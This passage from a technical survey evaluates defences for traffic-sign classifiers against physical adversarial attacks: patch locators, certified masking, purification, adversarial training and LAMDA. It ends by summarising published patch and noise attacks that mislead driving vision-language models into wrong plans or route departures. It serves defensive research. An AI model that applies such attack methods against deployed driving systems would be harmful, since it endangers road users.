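A patch locator searches for a region that doesn't belong in the image and covers or removes it before the main network reads the rest. NutNet does this with a generative network, which has learned what ordinary images look like. In such a design, let $R(x_r)$ be the network's reconstruction of region $r$. The locator covers the region if

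$$\lVert x_r - R(x_r) \rVert > \tau,$$

because the network reproduces familiar content well and unfamiliar content badly. The threshold $\tau$ sets the trade-off. A low value catches more stickers but also covers more of the genuine sign. SAC, another locator, outlines suspicious regions and masks them, while NAPGuard uses an additional detector to find patches.

Ma, Wang and colleagues tested all three in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their attack, DiffSign, generates fake signs, so covering the picture completely is the right response.

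| Locator | Fake signs still accepted (%) | Genuine signs still detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83 | 97 |
| SAC | 58 | not reported |
| NutNet | 44 | 4 |

Without a defence, the attack succeeded 82.7% of the time on average across eight detectors. With NAPGuard, the detector still noticed almost all the genuine signs, but the defence seems to have stopped very few fakes. NutNet stopped more than half of the fakes, but it also made the detector miss nearly all the genuine signs. With NutNet, the detector was about eleven times as likely to accept a fake sign as to notice a genuine one.

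Ma and colleagues explain that the pictures look so natural that a locator must either cover both kinds of sign or leave both alone. That fits NAPGuard, but it doesn't fully explain why NutNet removed genuine signs much more often than fakes. They also suggest that NutNet reacts too strongly to anything patch-like. A traffic sign may look more like a patch than a picture of a panda does, because it is compact and brightly coloured, with sharp borders. A lower sensitivity might have given a more useful balance, and a curve over many thresholds would be more informative than a single pair of numbers for each locator.

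We can infer little about ordinary stickers from these results. A crude RP2 pattern is easier to spot than a natural-looking picture but harder to cover well, because the locator also hides the part of the sign underneath, and the classifier then has to classify a sign with a piece missing. Wu and colleagues' rectangle-trained networks would pair well with a locator, since they have learned to handle missing pieces. Covering a shadow makes little sense even if the locator finds it, because greying out half a sign removes more information than the shadow did.

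ContraNet checks whether the meaning of an image fits the features behind the network's answer, without covering any part of the image, and raises an alarm if they conflict. It detected DiffSign pictures without text but missed those with text, including some whose text people may not be able to read. Ma and colleagues infer that ContraNet gives particular weight to text, as people do. When the researchers removed the text from the description used to generate a stop sign, only 19% of human participants still recognised one, compared with 35% when they removed the shape.

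One recommended defence is to build detectors that rely more on text, so that an attacker would have to include writing that shows people the sign is fake. This should help against fake stop signs, but it could hurt if someone puts a sticker across the digits of a real speed-limit sign, because the detector would depend more on the part the sticker covers.

### A guarantee for small patches

Every result so far depends on the attacks that someone happened to try. A certified patch defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer, whatever its pattern and position. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) achieve this in *PatchCleanser* with a set of masks, chosen so that at least one of them completely covers any patch of the permitted size. The procedure works with any classifier:

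1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, output that answer.
2. If they don't, take each minority answer and add a second mask, again trying every position. If the answer stays the same every time, output it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, output the majority answer.

The guarantee holds for an image if the classifier labels its clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one of the first masks covers it, so at least one answer is correct, and that answer stays correct under every second mask. A wrong minority answer can't pass step 2, because one of the second masks covers the patch and the classifier then gives the correct answer. If the majority is wrong, the correct minority answer passes step 2 and becomes the final output.

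On ImageNet, *PatchCleanser* reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the image. An attacker limited to one such patch cannot push accuracy below 62.1%, even with full knowledge of the defence. This is the only figure in this section with such a guarantee.

The condition is hard to meet, though. In an image of 224×224 pixels, a patch covering 2% of the area measures about 32×32. With 36 masks in a 6×6 grid, each mask has to be 64 pixels wide to ensure that at least one fully covers the patch wherever it is. Each mask then has four times the area of the patch, and two masks together can hide 16% of the image.

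Speed-limit signs are hard to certify this way. A German "30" differs from an "80" only in the first digit, and two masks of that size could cover the whole digit in a tightly cropped image. The classifier then couldn't distinguish the two signs, so it couldn't meet the condition for both, however accurate it is on clean images. A stop sign has a unique shape and should be much easier to certify. An average over all classes could hide this difference, so a traffic sign study should report certified accuracy for each class.

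The guarantee also covers only a patch that is small compared with real stickers. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' physical test used two separate, much larger bars, so a guarantee for one patch of 2% doesn't apply. A developer can use larger masks or allow for two patches, but the classifier must then recognise signs from even less of the image. The guarantee doesn't cover shadows across half a sign or faint noise over all of it.

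The defence also needs much more computation. With 36 masks, it runs the classifier at least 36 times on every image, including those that nobody has attacked. *PatchCURE* (2023), a later paper from the same group, reports that strong certified defences usually need 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended network. *PatchCURE* reduces this by applying the masks inside the network. Each feature in the early layers depends on only a small area of the image, so a patch can affect only a limited group of features, and only the later layers have to run repeatedly. Its fastest version takes about as long as an undefended network but is somewhat less accurate and robust than the slower versions.

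### Damage that looks natural

Rust, cracks and faded paint change a sign in many places, so a defence that locates or masks the altered area has no single spot to target. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, used such damage in an attack called AdvWT. They trained an image generator on about 2,300 photographs each of damaged and undamaged signs, then searched the kinds of damage it can produce for one that causes a misreading. The largest connected region made up 28% of the area altered by AdvWT, compared with 52% for a shadow.

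They tested three defences with a ResNet-18. The first is adversarial training, with simulated damage on half of the training images. The other two are purifiers, which try to restore the image before classification. Diffusion purification adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image and then has a generative model remove it. In its basic form, the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\, x + \sqrt{1-a}\, \epsilon, \qquad 0 < a < 1,$$

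where a smaller $a$ means more noise. The noise should drown out the alteration, after which the model fills in what it considers plausible. Irshad and colleagues apply this to a compressed version of the image. DISCO instead rebuilds the image piece by piece from local information, after training on pairs of clean and AdvWT-damaged signs.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent. "Hybrid" is a mixed set with 14 classes and 604 test images, and GTSRB-HQ contains 309 high-quality test images from ten GTSRB classes. The undefended baselines differ slightly between the training and purification experiments, so the first row shows both.

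| Defence | Hybrid: clean | Hybrid: AdvWT | GTSRB-HQ: clean | GTSRB-HQ: AdvWT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (training / purification baseline) | 96.5 / 96.2 | 4.6 / 3.5 | 99.6 / 99.7 | 1.3 / 0.3 |
| Adversarial training | 98.0 | 50.7 | 99.6 | 36.4 |
| Diffusion purification | 91.7 | 52.5 | 86.4 | 48.5 |
| DISCO | 95.7 | 39.1 | 90.0 | 47.9 |

All three defences raised accuracy by at least 35 points, but even the best result was only a little over 50%. On the Hybrid set, adversarial training was the clear choice because it matched diffusion purification to within about 11 images under attack and did not lower clean accuracy. On GTSRB-HQ, the purifiers resisted the attack better but misread many more clean signs. Diffusion purification lost 41 of the 309, and DISCO lost 30.

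These losses on clean images fit how diffusion purification works. A crack can stand out as strongly as the stroke of a digit, so noise that hides one also hides the other, and the model may fill in the hidden part incorrectly. The model also receives an automatically generated description of the image, but a description that mentions a round red and white sign without its number doesn't help restore a speed limit.

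The comparison probably favours the purifiers. Irshad and colleagues normally compute the attack against the network they are testing, so the retrained network would face an attack computed against it. They report the purifiers' accuracy on attacked images after cleaning, but don't describe any attack that takes the purifier into account. An attacker who searched for damage that survives purification would probably do better.

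They also ran shadow, laser and reflected-light attacks against undefended networks, with success rates of 74%, 56% and 91% respectively on ResNet-18 and the Hybrid set. They report no such tests for the defended versions, although they had everything they needed to run them.

Training against AdvWT, an artificial attack, also helped the network recognise signs with real damage, which cars meet every day. An ordinary network classified 90.1% of these signs correctly, compared with 93.4% for one trained with common image corruptions such as blur and fog, and 95.4% for one trained with AdvWT damage.

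## Why does clean accuracy fall, and when is the loss worth it?

Training on simulated rust and cracks did not reduce clean accuracy in the tests by Irshad and colleagues, but most of the other defences made networks worse at reading unaltered signs. These losses have different causes. One is that a filter can erase a thin stroke or a colour before the image reaches the classifier. If a "30" and an "80" look the same after filtering, training cannot help the classifier tell them apart.

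A patch locator such as NutNet can cover part of a genuine sign by mistake. Suppose it does this to 10% of clean signs, and the classifier labels 98% of uncovered signs correctly but only 70% of partly covered ones. Clean accuracy is then 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%.

Adversarial training removes nothing from the image, so its loss of clean accuracy is harder to explain. The usual explanation is that an ordinary network relies partly on faint cues that help on clean images but are easy for an attacker to reverse, and that adversarial training makes the network ignore them. Researchers disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable.

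### A task where the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable for at least one artificial task. The task has the same form as the one Tramèr and Boneh used for their theorem about two attacks. It has one strong feature that is right with probability $p$ and $d$ weak features, each shifted on average by $\eta$ towards the correct answer.

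If $p$ is 95% and $\eta$ is $3/\sqrt{d}$, the strong feature alone gives the right answer 95% of the time, and the average of the weak features gives it more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by $2\eta$ can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so a classifier that uses only their average is right less than 1% of the time.

The difficulty lies in the examples where the two kinds of evidence disagree. On clean data, this happens mostly in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. Under attack, it happens in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell which situation it is in. If it follows the weak features in a share $w$ of these conflicts, and we ignore the rare clean examples where the weak features are wrong, its accuracies are

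$$A_{\text{clean}} = 0.95 + 0.05\,w, \qquad A_{\text{attack}} = 0.95\,(1 - w).$$

Every percentage point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers the maximum accuracy under attack by 19 points. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76% under attack, and one with 99% can reach at most 19%. In general, if clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, accuracy under attack is at most $\delta p/(1-p)$. More training data can't change this, because the trade-off comes from the task itself.

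Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in a simple classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave some weight to pixels only weakly related to the answer, and adversarial training removed those weights. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though in a much simpler model than a sign network.

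### Why separated classes should allow both

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They call a dataset $r$-separated if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They then prove that some classifier is perfectly accurate on such data and withstands every alteration up to size $r$. For each class $i$, it computes

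$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\text{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}_i),$$

where $\mathcal{X}_i$ is the set of all possible images in that class, and chooses the class with the smallest value. For a clean image, the value is 0 for the correct class and at least 2 for every other class. An alteration of size $r$ can change each value by at most 1, so no other class can overtake the correct one.

The team measured these distances on four datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value. SVHN is the closest of the four to speed-limit signs because it contains photographs of house numbers. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones. The table gives the smallest distance between images of different classes as a multiple of the usual noise limit.

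| Dataset | Usual noise limit | Between two training images (× limit) | Between a test and a training image (× limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 36 | 45 |

Apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images, every distance is more than twice the noise limit, as the theorem requires. The artificial task doesn't meet this condition, because its strong feature sometimes has the value of the wrong class and its weak features overlap.

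The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but not how to find it. The classifier in the proof requires every possible image of each class, and a developer has only a sample. A new image may be far from all the training images of other classes without being close to any in its own class.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that current methods can make a network both accurate and robust on its training images, but that this doesn't carry over to new ones. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images, compared with 93.8% for ordinary training. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on the training images and 43.5% on the test images.

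Dropout prevented part of the loss in clean accuracy. On SVHN, training on a weighted mix of clean and attacked images lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 percentage points without dropout and 1.5 points with it, compared with ordinary training under the same dropout setting. Dropout also raised the method's accuracy under noise from 51.4% to 55.2%.

### Which explanation fits traffic signs?

For faint noise on good images, the evidence favours Yang and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues trained LISA-CNN on noise of up to 8 brightness levels, its accuracy under noise of that strength rose from 24.7% to 76.2%, while its clean accuracy stayed at 98.7%. Training with a limit of 4 levels raised clean accuracy slightly, to 99.1%, and clean accuracy fell substantially only with a limit of 32 levels.

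However, Wu and colleagues chose the 16 classes with the best images, partly to avoid extremely blurred ones. When the symbol on a sign is hard to read, faint cues may be the only evidence left. A network that ignores them could therefore lose more accuracy on GTSRB, which includes images only 15 pixels across.

Even if the artificial task describes GTSRB well, the loss should be small. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks may outperform people on some benchmarks by using fragile cues that people ignore. On GTSRB, people reach 98.84% accuracy and the best network 99.71%, so a network that relied only on the cues people use might lose about one percentage point. This estimate is rough, since people also make careless mistakes and a network may not learn to read signs as well as they do, but it is far below the 20 points or more that some studies report.

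Yang and colleagues didn't measure any traffic sign dataset, and dark images could weaken their argument. In daylight, a black digit may differ from its white background by 150 brightness levels. At dusk, the digit might be at level 40 and the background at 50. Noise of 8 levels could then turn a "30" and an "80" into the same image. A classifier that never changed its answer under such noise would have to give both signs the same answer, so it would misread one of them even without an attack.

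For physical attacks, separation has to be measured differently, by whether an allowed alteration can make signs of two classes look the same. A shadow usually can't, because the outlines remain visible. A sticker large enough to cover the first digit of a speed limit can, but the same sticker would leave the shape of a stop sign intact. Defending against large stickers on similar signs should therefore conflict more with clean accuracy than defending against shadows.

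Later work hasn't settled the general dispute. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) treats the network's capacity as another cause of the trade-off, and mentions a line of research in which the trade-off is inevitable because the alteration changes the image's true class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) supports the view that robust classifiers are possible but hard to learn in a form that works on new images, and emphasises the amount of training data.

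*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) takes a position closer to that of Tsipras and colleagues. It argues that models can raise their ordinary accuracy by using shortcuts that stop working when conditions change, so training that discourages these shortcuts lowers accuracy on the original data. It proposes relying on features with a stable causal link to the answer and judging models under changed conditions. That would change what developers measure, but a network trained this way could still score lower on the original test set.

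The two sides partly answer different questions. Tsipras and colleagues explain why a network trained for clean accuracy may learn fragile cues, while Yang and colleagues show that a network doesn't always need them. Measuring the distances between GTSRB classes, separately for dark and bright images, would show how far Yang and colleagues' argument applies to traffic signs.

### A large loss on German signs

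Adversarial training sharply reduced YOLOv5-cls's clean accuracy on German signs in *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025). *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, which appears to be a later version of the same study, adds ViT-small. In rounded figures, YOLOv5-cls's accuracy fell from 95% to 74% on clean images and rose from 56% to 69% under shadows, while ViT-small's fell from 96% to 68% and rose from 23% to 60%.

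The team doesn't say which attack it used in training, how strong the attack was or how long training lasted. It cites the standard method, which trains on bounded noise, and states that the test attacks were new to the networks. The training images therefore probably contained noise and no shadows. By contrast, *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) gives its full training settings for GTSRB, with a noise limit of 8 brightness levels and seven search steps of 2 levels each.

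Weak tuning could explain much of the clean loss. LISA-CNN lost less than 2 points even when trained on noise of 16 levels, and its accuracy at 32 levels, 65.6%, is similar to ViT-small's 68%. The noise limit may simply have been too high for these networks. The balance between clean and attacked images also matters. Many methods minimise a weighted sum of two losses,

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{attacked}},$$

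and *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (2022) notes that $\lambda = 1$, which means training only on attacked images, causes a significant drop in clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy can also be expected to fall more on GTSRB than on LISA. *Directional Adversarial Training for Cost Sensitive Deep Learning Classification Applications* (2019) reports that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more when classes look alike or have very different numbers of images. GTSRB has both problems, with several nearly identical speed-limit signs and very uneven class sizes. Finding out how much of the loss was avoidable would require training the same two networks with several noise limits and several values of $\lambda$, and reporting clean and robust accuracy for each combination.

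The gains under shadows are uncertain too. YOLOv5-cls still classified 56% of the shadowed signs correctly before training, while the paper lists 1.8% for GTSRB-CNN in earlier work that attacked that network directly. This suggests the team didn't search for new shadows against each network it tested. A direct attack on the trained networks could push accuracy well below 69% and 60%.

### How common would attacks have to be?

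If we take the figures at face value, we can calculate when adversarial training would raise average accuracy. Let $q$ be the share of signs that someone has attacked, $L$ the clean loss and $G$ the gain under attack. Training helps on average if

$$qG > (1-q)L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

More than about 62% of the signs on the road (21/34) would have to carry an adversarial shadow before the training helped YOLOv5-cls more than it hurt. For ViT-small, the threshold is about 43% (28/65).

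The next table applies the same formula to some other defences from earlier sections. The experiments used different attacks and test sets, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence and network | Attack | Clean loss (pp) | Gain (pp) | Break-even share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, YOLOv5-cls | Shadow | 21 | 13 | 62 |
| Adversarial training, ViT-small | Shadow | 28 | 37 | 43 |
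| Diffusion purification, ResNet-18 | AdvWT damage | 13.3 | 48.2 | 22 |
| JPEG compression, ResNet-18 | RP2 sticker | 1.8 | 8.7 | 17 |
| Rectangle training, LISA-CNN | Sticker on stop signs | 2.9 | 59.0 | 5 |
| Edge map and shadow training, GTSRB-CNN | Shadow | about 1 | 68.5 | about 1 |

Even 1% is probably far above the real share of attacked signs. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly encounter ordinary signs, so a designer who has to give up clean accuracy may decide against robustness. If one sign in a thousand carried an adversarial shadow, then over a million signs, adversarial training of YOLOv5-cls would prevent about 130 errors on attacked signs and cause about 210,000 on clean ones. The calculation is different for a defence that doesn't reduce clean accuracy, such as LAMDA. MohajerAnsari and colleagues report that it improves accuracy both on clean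 images and under all three attacks.

The formula also assumes a single type of attack, but JPEG compression on ResNet-18 lowers accuracy under shadows by 11.8 points. Even if every sign had either a sticker or a shadow on it, compression would raise average accuracy only if stickers were at least 1.4 times as common as shadows.

### Why the average is not enough

Average accuracy treats every mistake as equally serious. Reading "50" as "60" may have no consequences, while reading a stop sign as a speed limit can cause a crash. If a mistake under attack costs $C$ times as much as a mistake on a clean sign, the condition becomes

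$$C > \frac{(1-q)\,L}{q\,G}.$$

If one sign in a thousand is attacked, $C$ would have to exceed about 1,600 for YOLOv5-cls and 760 for ViT-small. Such ratios could be reasonable if most clean mistakes are harmless and attackers aim for crashes. But a network that misreads a quarter of ordinary signs would also miss real stop signs, so its clean mistakes wouldn't all be harmless.

Some mistakes do more harm than others partly because they last longer. A car films each sign several times and can combine the network's predictions. If mistakes in different frames were independent, a network with a 5% error rate would be wrong in at least three of five frames only about 0.1% of the time. At a 26% error rate, this would happen about 11% of the time. Combining frames helps less against a sticker because it stays on the sign in every frame. It also helps less when an unattacked sign is faded or dirty,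 for the same reason.

An attacker who wants to cause a crash can also choose a busy junction and the important sign class with the lowest robust accuracy. If 43 classes are equally common, average robust accuracy can be 69% even when accuracy on stop signs is 0%, as long as the other 42 classes average 70.6%. Yang and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can hide failures on rare classes in clean data too. A developer therefore needs both clean and robust accuracy for each class, along with the wrong answers the network gives.

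The share of attacked signs, $q$, can depend on the defence. Attacks that are rare now could become common, particularly if an easy method becomes widely known and many cars use the same network. A developer can't know $q$ in advance, so it makes more sense to set a minimum clean accuracy for each safety-critical class first, and then choose the most robust network that meets those minimums. The adversarially trained YOLOv5-cls and ViT-small would almost certainly fail such a requirement.

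## Can one defence improve robustness to every attack?

A developer who must meet fixed minimums for clean accuracy would like a defence that helps against every attack without lowering accuracy on ordinary signs. MohajerAnsari and colleagues claim nearly this much for LAMDA, their training method. There are similar hopes for large vision-language models, which lost less accuracy under shadows than small networks did, and for redesigned signs that are harder to confuse. LAMDA has the broadest results so far, but they all come from attacks computed against other networks.

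### How LAMDA uses descriptions of signs

LAMDA stands for Language-Anchored Model for Direction Alignment. Before training, the team gives sign images to NVILA, a vision-language model (VLM), which is a large model trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture. NVILA generates a one-sentence description of each sign's shape, colours, border and symbols, something like "white sign, red border, number 50" for a German 50 km/h limit. The team also records a short name for each class, such as "speed limit 50".

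OpenCLIP, a text encoder, turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For each class, the team averages the vectors and scales the result to length 1 to get a prototype. They do this separately for the descriptions and the names, which gives two banks of prototypes, $e^{\text{desc}}$ and $e^{\text{name}}$, that stay fixed during training.

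The backbone turns an image into features, and a small extra network, the adapter, converts these into a vector $\hat t$ of the same kind as the prototypes. The alignment loss compares $\hat t$ with the description of every class $c$ and rewards a match with the correct class $y$:

$$S_c = \frac{\hat t \cdot e_c^{\text{desc}}}{\tau}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log \frac{\exp(S_y)}{\sum_c \exp(S_c)}.$$

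The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, $\tau$ is 0.1, and the image vector has a similarity of 0.8 to the correct description and 0.6 to the other. Dividing by $\tau$ gives scores of 8 and 6, so the correct class gets a probability of 88%, and training pushes the features further toward that class.

The prototype loss acts on the classifier's ordinary output scores $o$. It compares them with soft targets based on how similar the class names are:

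$$q_c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{e_y^{\text{name}} \cdot e_c^{\text{name}}}{\tau_p}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}} = \text{BCE}\!\left(\frac{o}{\tau_s},\, q\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalises the gap between each class's score and its target. With $\tau_p = 1$, a similarity of 1.0 gives a target of 0.73, 0.9 gives 0.71 and 0.6 gives 0.65. The correct class's target is only slightly higher than the others, so this loss mostly trains the network to recognise which classes resemble each other and to avoid extreme scores, a little like label smoothing.

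Training minimises the ordinary classification loss plus both new terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}}.$$

Afterwards, the team discards the adapter and both banks, leaving a standard backbone and classifier that need no more time or memory in the car than an undefended network.

### Gains in every column

MohajerAnsari and colleagues report that LAMDA improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of attack, backbone and dataset, and had the largest gain of the ten methods in 19 of them. The table gives the changes from the undefended network in percentage points.

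| Dataset and backbone | Clean | Light | Shadow | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | +4.0 | +3.6 | +12.5 | +4.4 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | +3.9 | +2.3 | +9.3 | +5.1 |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | +0.5 | +1.0 | +3.3 | +2.2 |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | +1.0 | +4.3 | +8.2 | +1.9 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | −0.2 | +2.4 | +4.7 | +3.6 |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | +0.9 | +13.2 | +6.5 | +7.9 |
| LISA, Swin-T | +0.9 | +11.3 | +4.5 | +2.1 |
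| LISA, ViT-B/16 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +10.2 | +2.8 |

Random variation between training runs is unlikely to produce 24 gains and no losses. But these gains did not make every network robust. On LISA, ViT-B/16 with LAMDA still misclassified more than half of the signs under light spots and under stickers.

The team also trained networks with every combination of 0, 1 and 2 for the weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$. These are some of the gains under shadows on GTSRB, in percentage points:

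| $\lambda$ (descriptions) | $\mu$ (names) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| 0 | 1 | +4.9 | +3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | +12.5 | +9.3 |
| 2 | 1 | +5.1 | +3.4 |

Using both losses together gave a much larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. The gain peaked in a surprisingly narrow range of weights, since doubling $\lambda$ removed more than half of it. On clean images and under light-based attack, ResNet-18 with both weights at 2 did worse than with no defence. One setting was best overall for both datasets, although the right balance between losses usually depends on the network and the data. Several training runs at each of a few intermediate weights, such as 0.5 and 1.5, would show whether the peak is real.

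A control experiment tested whether any extra loss would have helped, by replacing both banks with prototypes of irrelevant content and retraining ResNet-18 on GTSRB. Clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points and accuracy under shadows fell by 6.4, whereas the original banks had raised accuracy under shadows by 12.5. The content of the banks therefore clearly matters. However, irrelevant text also teaches the network false similarities between signs, which could do harm by itself. A bank built from a plain table of shapes, colours and symbols would better test whether LAMDA needs language. The control also covers only one network, one dataset and one of the three attacks.

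### Clean accuracy that looks too good

LAMDA's 99.99% clean accuracy on all four GTSRB backbones is unusually high. The best network on INI's list reached 99.71%, or about 37 errors on the full test set. NVILA, the much larger model that wrote the descriptions, reached at most 99.14% when the same group trained it to recognise these signs.

If the test set had about 10,300 images, as the small changes in the results suggest, LAMDA reduced ResNet-18's errors from about 410 to one. A single mislabelled image could explain why all four networks stop just short of 100%, but not how a training method that adds no new images removed the other 400 or so, some of which probably involved very small or blurred signs. On LISA, clean accuracy with LAMDA ranges from 99.1% to 99.8%, which looks more ordinary.

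None of this proves the gains under attack wrong, but they come from the same networks and table. MohajerAnsari and colleagues have announced a public code repository, so another group could retrain ResNet-18 on the official GTSRB split and check both figures.

### One sign at four distances

The team also tested LAMDA on a real sign. They stuck two printed bars on an American "speed limit 35" sign and photographed it from 76, 203, 292 and 458 cm. Each of the four backbones classified all four photographs. They were right in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 of 16 with LAMDA.

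The 16 trials are not independent, because every network was tested on the same four photographs of one sign with one sticker design. If glare hid a digit in one photograph, it could have caused four errors. The networks also learned from the same training images, so they are likely to share weaknesses. Even if the trials were independent, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

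The distances are also short. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 458 cm in a third of a second, so a useful system would have to read the sign from much further away. The result is encouraging, but it shows only that LAMDA helped with this one sticker.

The biggest gap in the evidence is still the lack of an adaptive attack. LAMDA may have trained the networks to rely on features that survive shadows. Or it may only have made them less similar to GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN, so that attacks computed against those two networks transfer less well. In that case, much of the gain could vanish if an attacker targeted the LAMDA network itself. This should be easy to test, because a LAMDA network is an ordinary classifier and the existing shadow and sticker attacks would run on it unchanged.

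### Are vision-language models robust by nature?

LAMDA builds on the same group's earlier observation that VLMs resist shadows much better than small networks, even without adversarial training. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested six VLMs on GTSRB. Before any training on signs, the models identified only 1% to 31% of the signs correctly, so the team fine-tuned them (continued their training) on sign images. They did this once for signs alone and once for signs, lane keeping and vehicle detection together. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

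| Model | Storage (GB) | Clean, signs only | Shadow, signs only | Shadow, three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVILA-8B | 15.2 | 99.0 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| LLaVA-13B | 26.2 | 97.2 | 86.5 | 89.0 |
| LLaVA-7B | 13.6 | 95.9 | 80.1 | 86.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 16.6 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 81.7 |
| MoE-LLaVA | 11.2 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |
| MobileVLM | 6.0 | 88.2 | 79.6 | 79.1 |

The paper's introduction gives NVILA's figure under attack as near 98% and Qwen-VL's as near 83%. The table matches the figure for Qwen-VL but not the one for NVILA. The table is more credible here, because the text elsewhere gives the smallest loss of any VLM on signs as 8.62 points, and NVILA would have lost only about one point if it had stayed near 98%.

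Even 86% is far better than the 56% of YOLOv5-cls and the 23% of ViT-small under the same attack, but those two models are weak baselines. In the group's newer comparison, an undefended Swin-T reached 71% under shadows and a ViT-B/16 trained with LAMDA reached 76%, though possibly on different images. Much of the VLMs' advantage might therefore come from their size and the huge variety of images in their original training, rather than from language. One test would be to put an ordinary classifier on top of NVILA's image encoder alone and train it on the same signs.

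Size is also the main practical obstacle. A ResNet-18 takes up less than 50 MB, while NVILA needs 15.2 GB. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, NVILA took 80 milliseconds per image and LLaVA-7B took 851. The team gives 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for perception in a car. Storing LLaVA-7B's weights with less precision saves memory but slowed the model to 2.2 seconds per image with 8 bits and 11.7 seconds with 4 bits.

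The team suggests running a VLM alongside the existing perception system and passing both results to the planning software. The car would then need a rule for when the two disagree. If it always trusted the VLM, it would gain little from the existing system. If it braked at every disagreement, a harmless shadow could cause an accident.

### Attacks aimed at the large models

The shadows in these tests were not computed against the VLMs, so the evidence doesn't fully support the word "inherently" in the paper's title. In *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared attacks with and without access to the target model. They used DriveLM and Dolphins, two VLMs that answer questions about traffic scenes, and added noise of up to 10% of the brightness range to the whole image. The table shows an overall score for the answers,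 which combines several measures and isn't an accuracy.

| Attack | DriveLM | Dolphins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.55 | 42.63 |
| Computed against the other model | 49.06 | 39.54 |
| Computed against the model itself | 39.58 | 32.99 |

Direct attacks did two to three times as much damage as transferred ones, but transferred attacks can still be effective. Noise computed against DriveLM lowered the score of GPT-4V, a general vision-language model from OpenAI, from 49.89 to 35.13.

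The attack made a real test vehicle leave its route in 7 of 10 runs, compared with none of 10 without the attack. But Zhang and colleagues added the noise directly to the camera image, which an attacker can't do with a sticker.

Physical patches have also worked without access to the target model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, report that their attack reduced a VLM-driven vehicle's route completion by 61%. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes patches that make a model plan as if it had seen a stop sign. The patches succeeded in 38.5% of tests on LLaVA-v1.6-13B and 37.4% on GPT-4o.

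In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), one targeted attack on the image input defeated the ordinary version of LLaVA, a vision-language model, but none of the adversarially trained versions. The adversarially trained models were still vulnerable to noise. For one of them, accuracy on questions about text in pictures, a skill needed to read speed limits, fell from 42.7% to 29.8% under noise and to 17.7% under stronger noise.

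These experiments used driving questions and general pictures, so they don't show how a VLM fine-tuned on signs would cope with shadows optimised to fool it. As recently as March 2026, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) described the robustness of such driving systems to physical attacks as unclear. Testing a fine-tuned VLM against these shadows would be practical. The shadow search averaged 127 queries per image against GTSRB-CNN. At 80 milliseconds per query, the same number would take NVILA about ten seconds per image, or a day and a half for the full GTSRB test set, though a more robust model would probably require a longer search.

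### A defence that chooses its response

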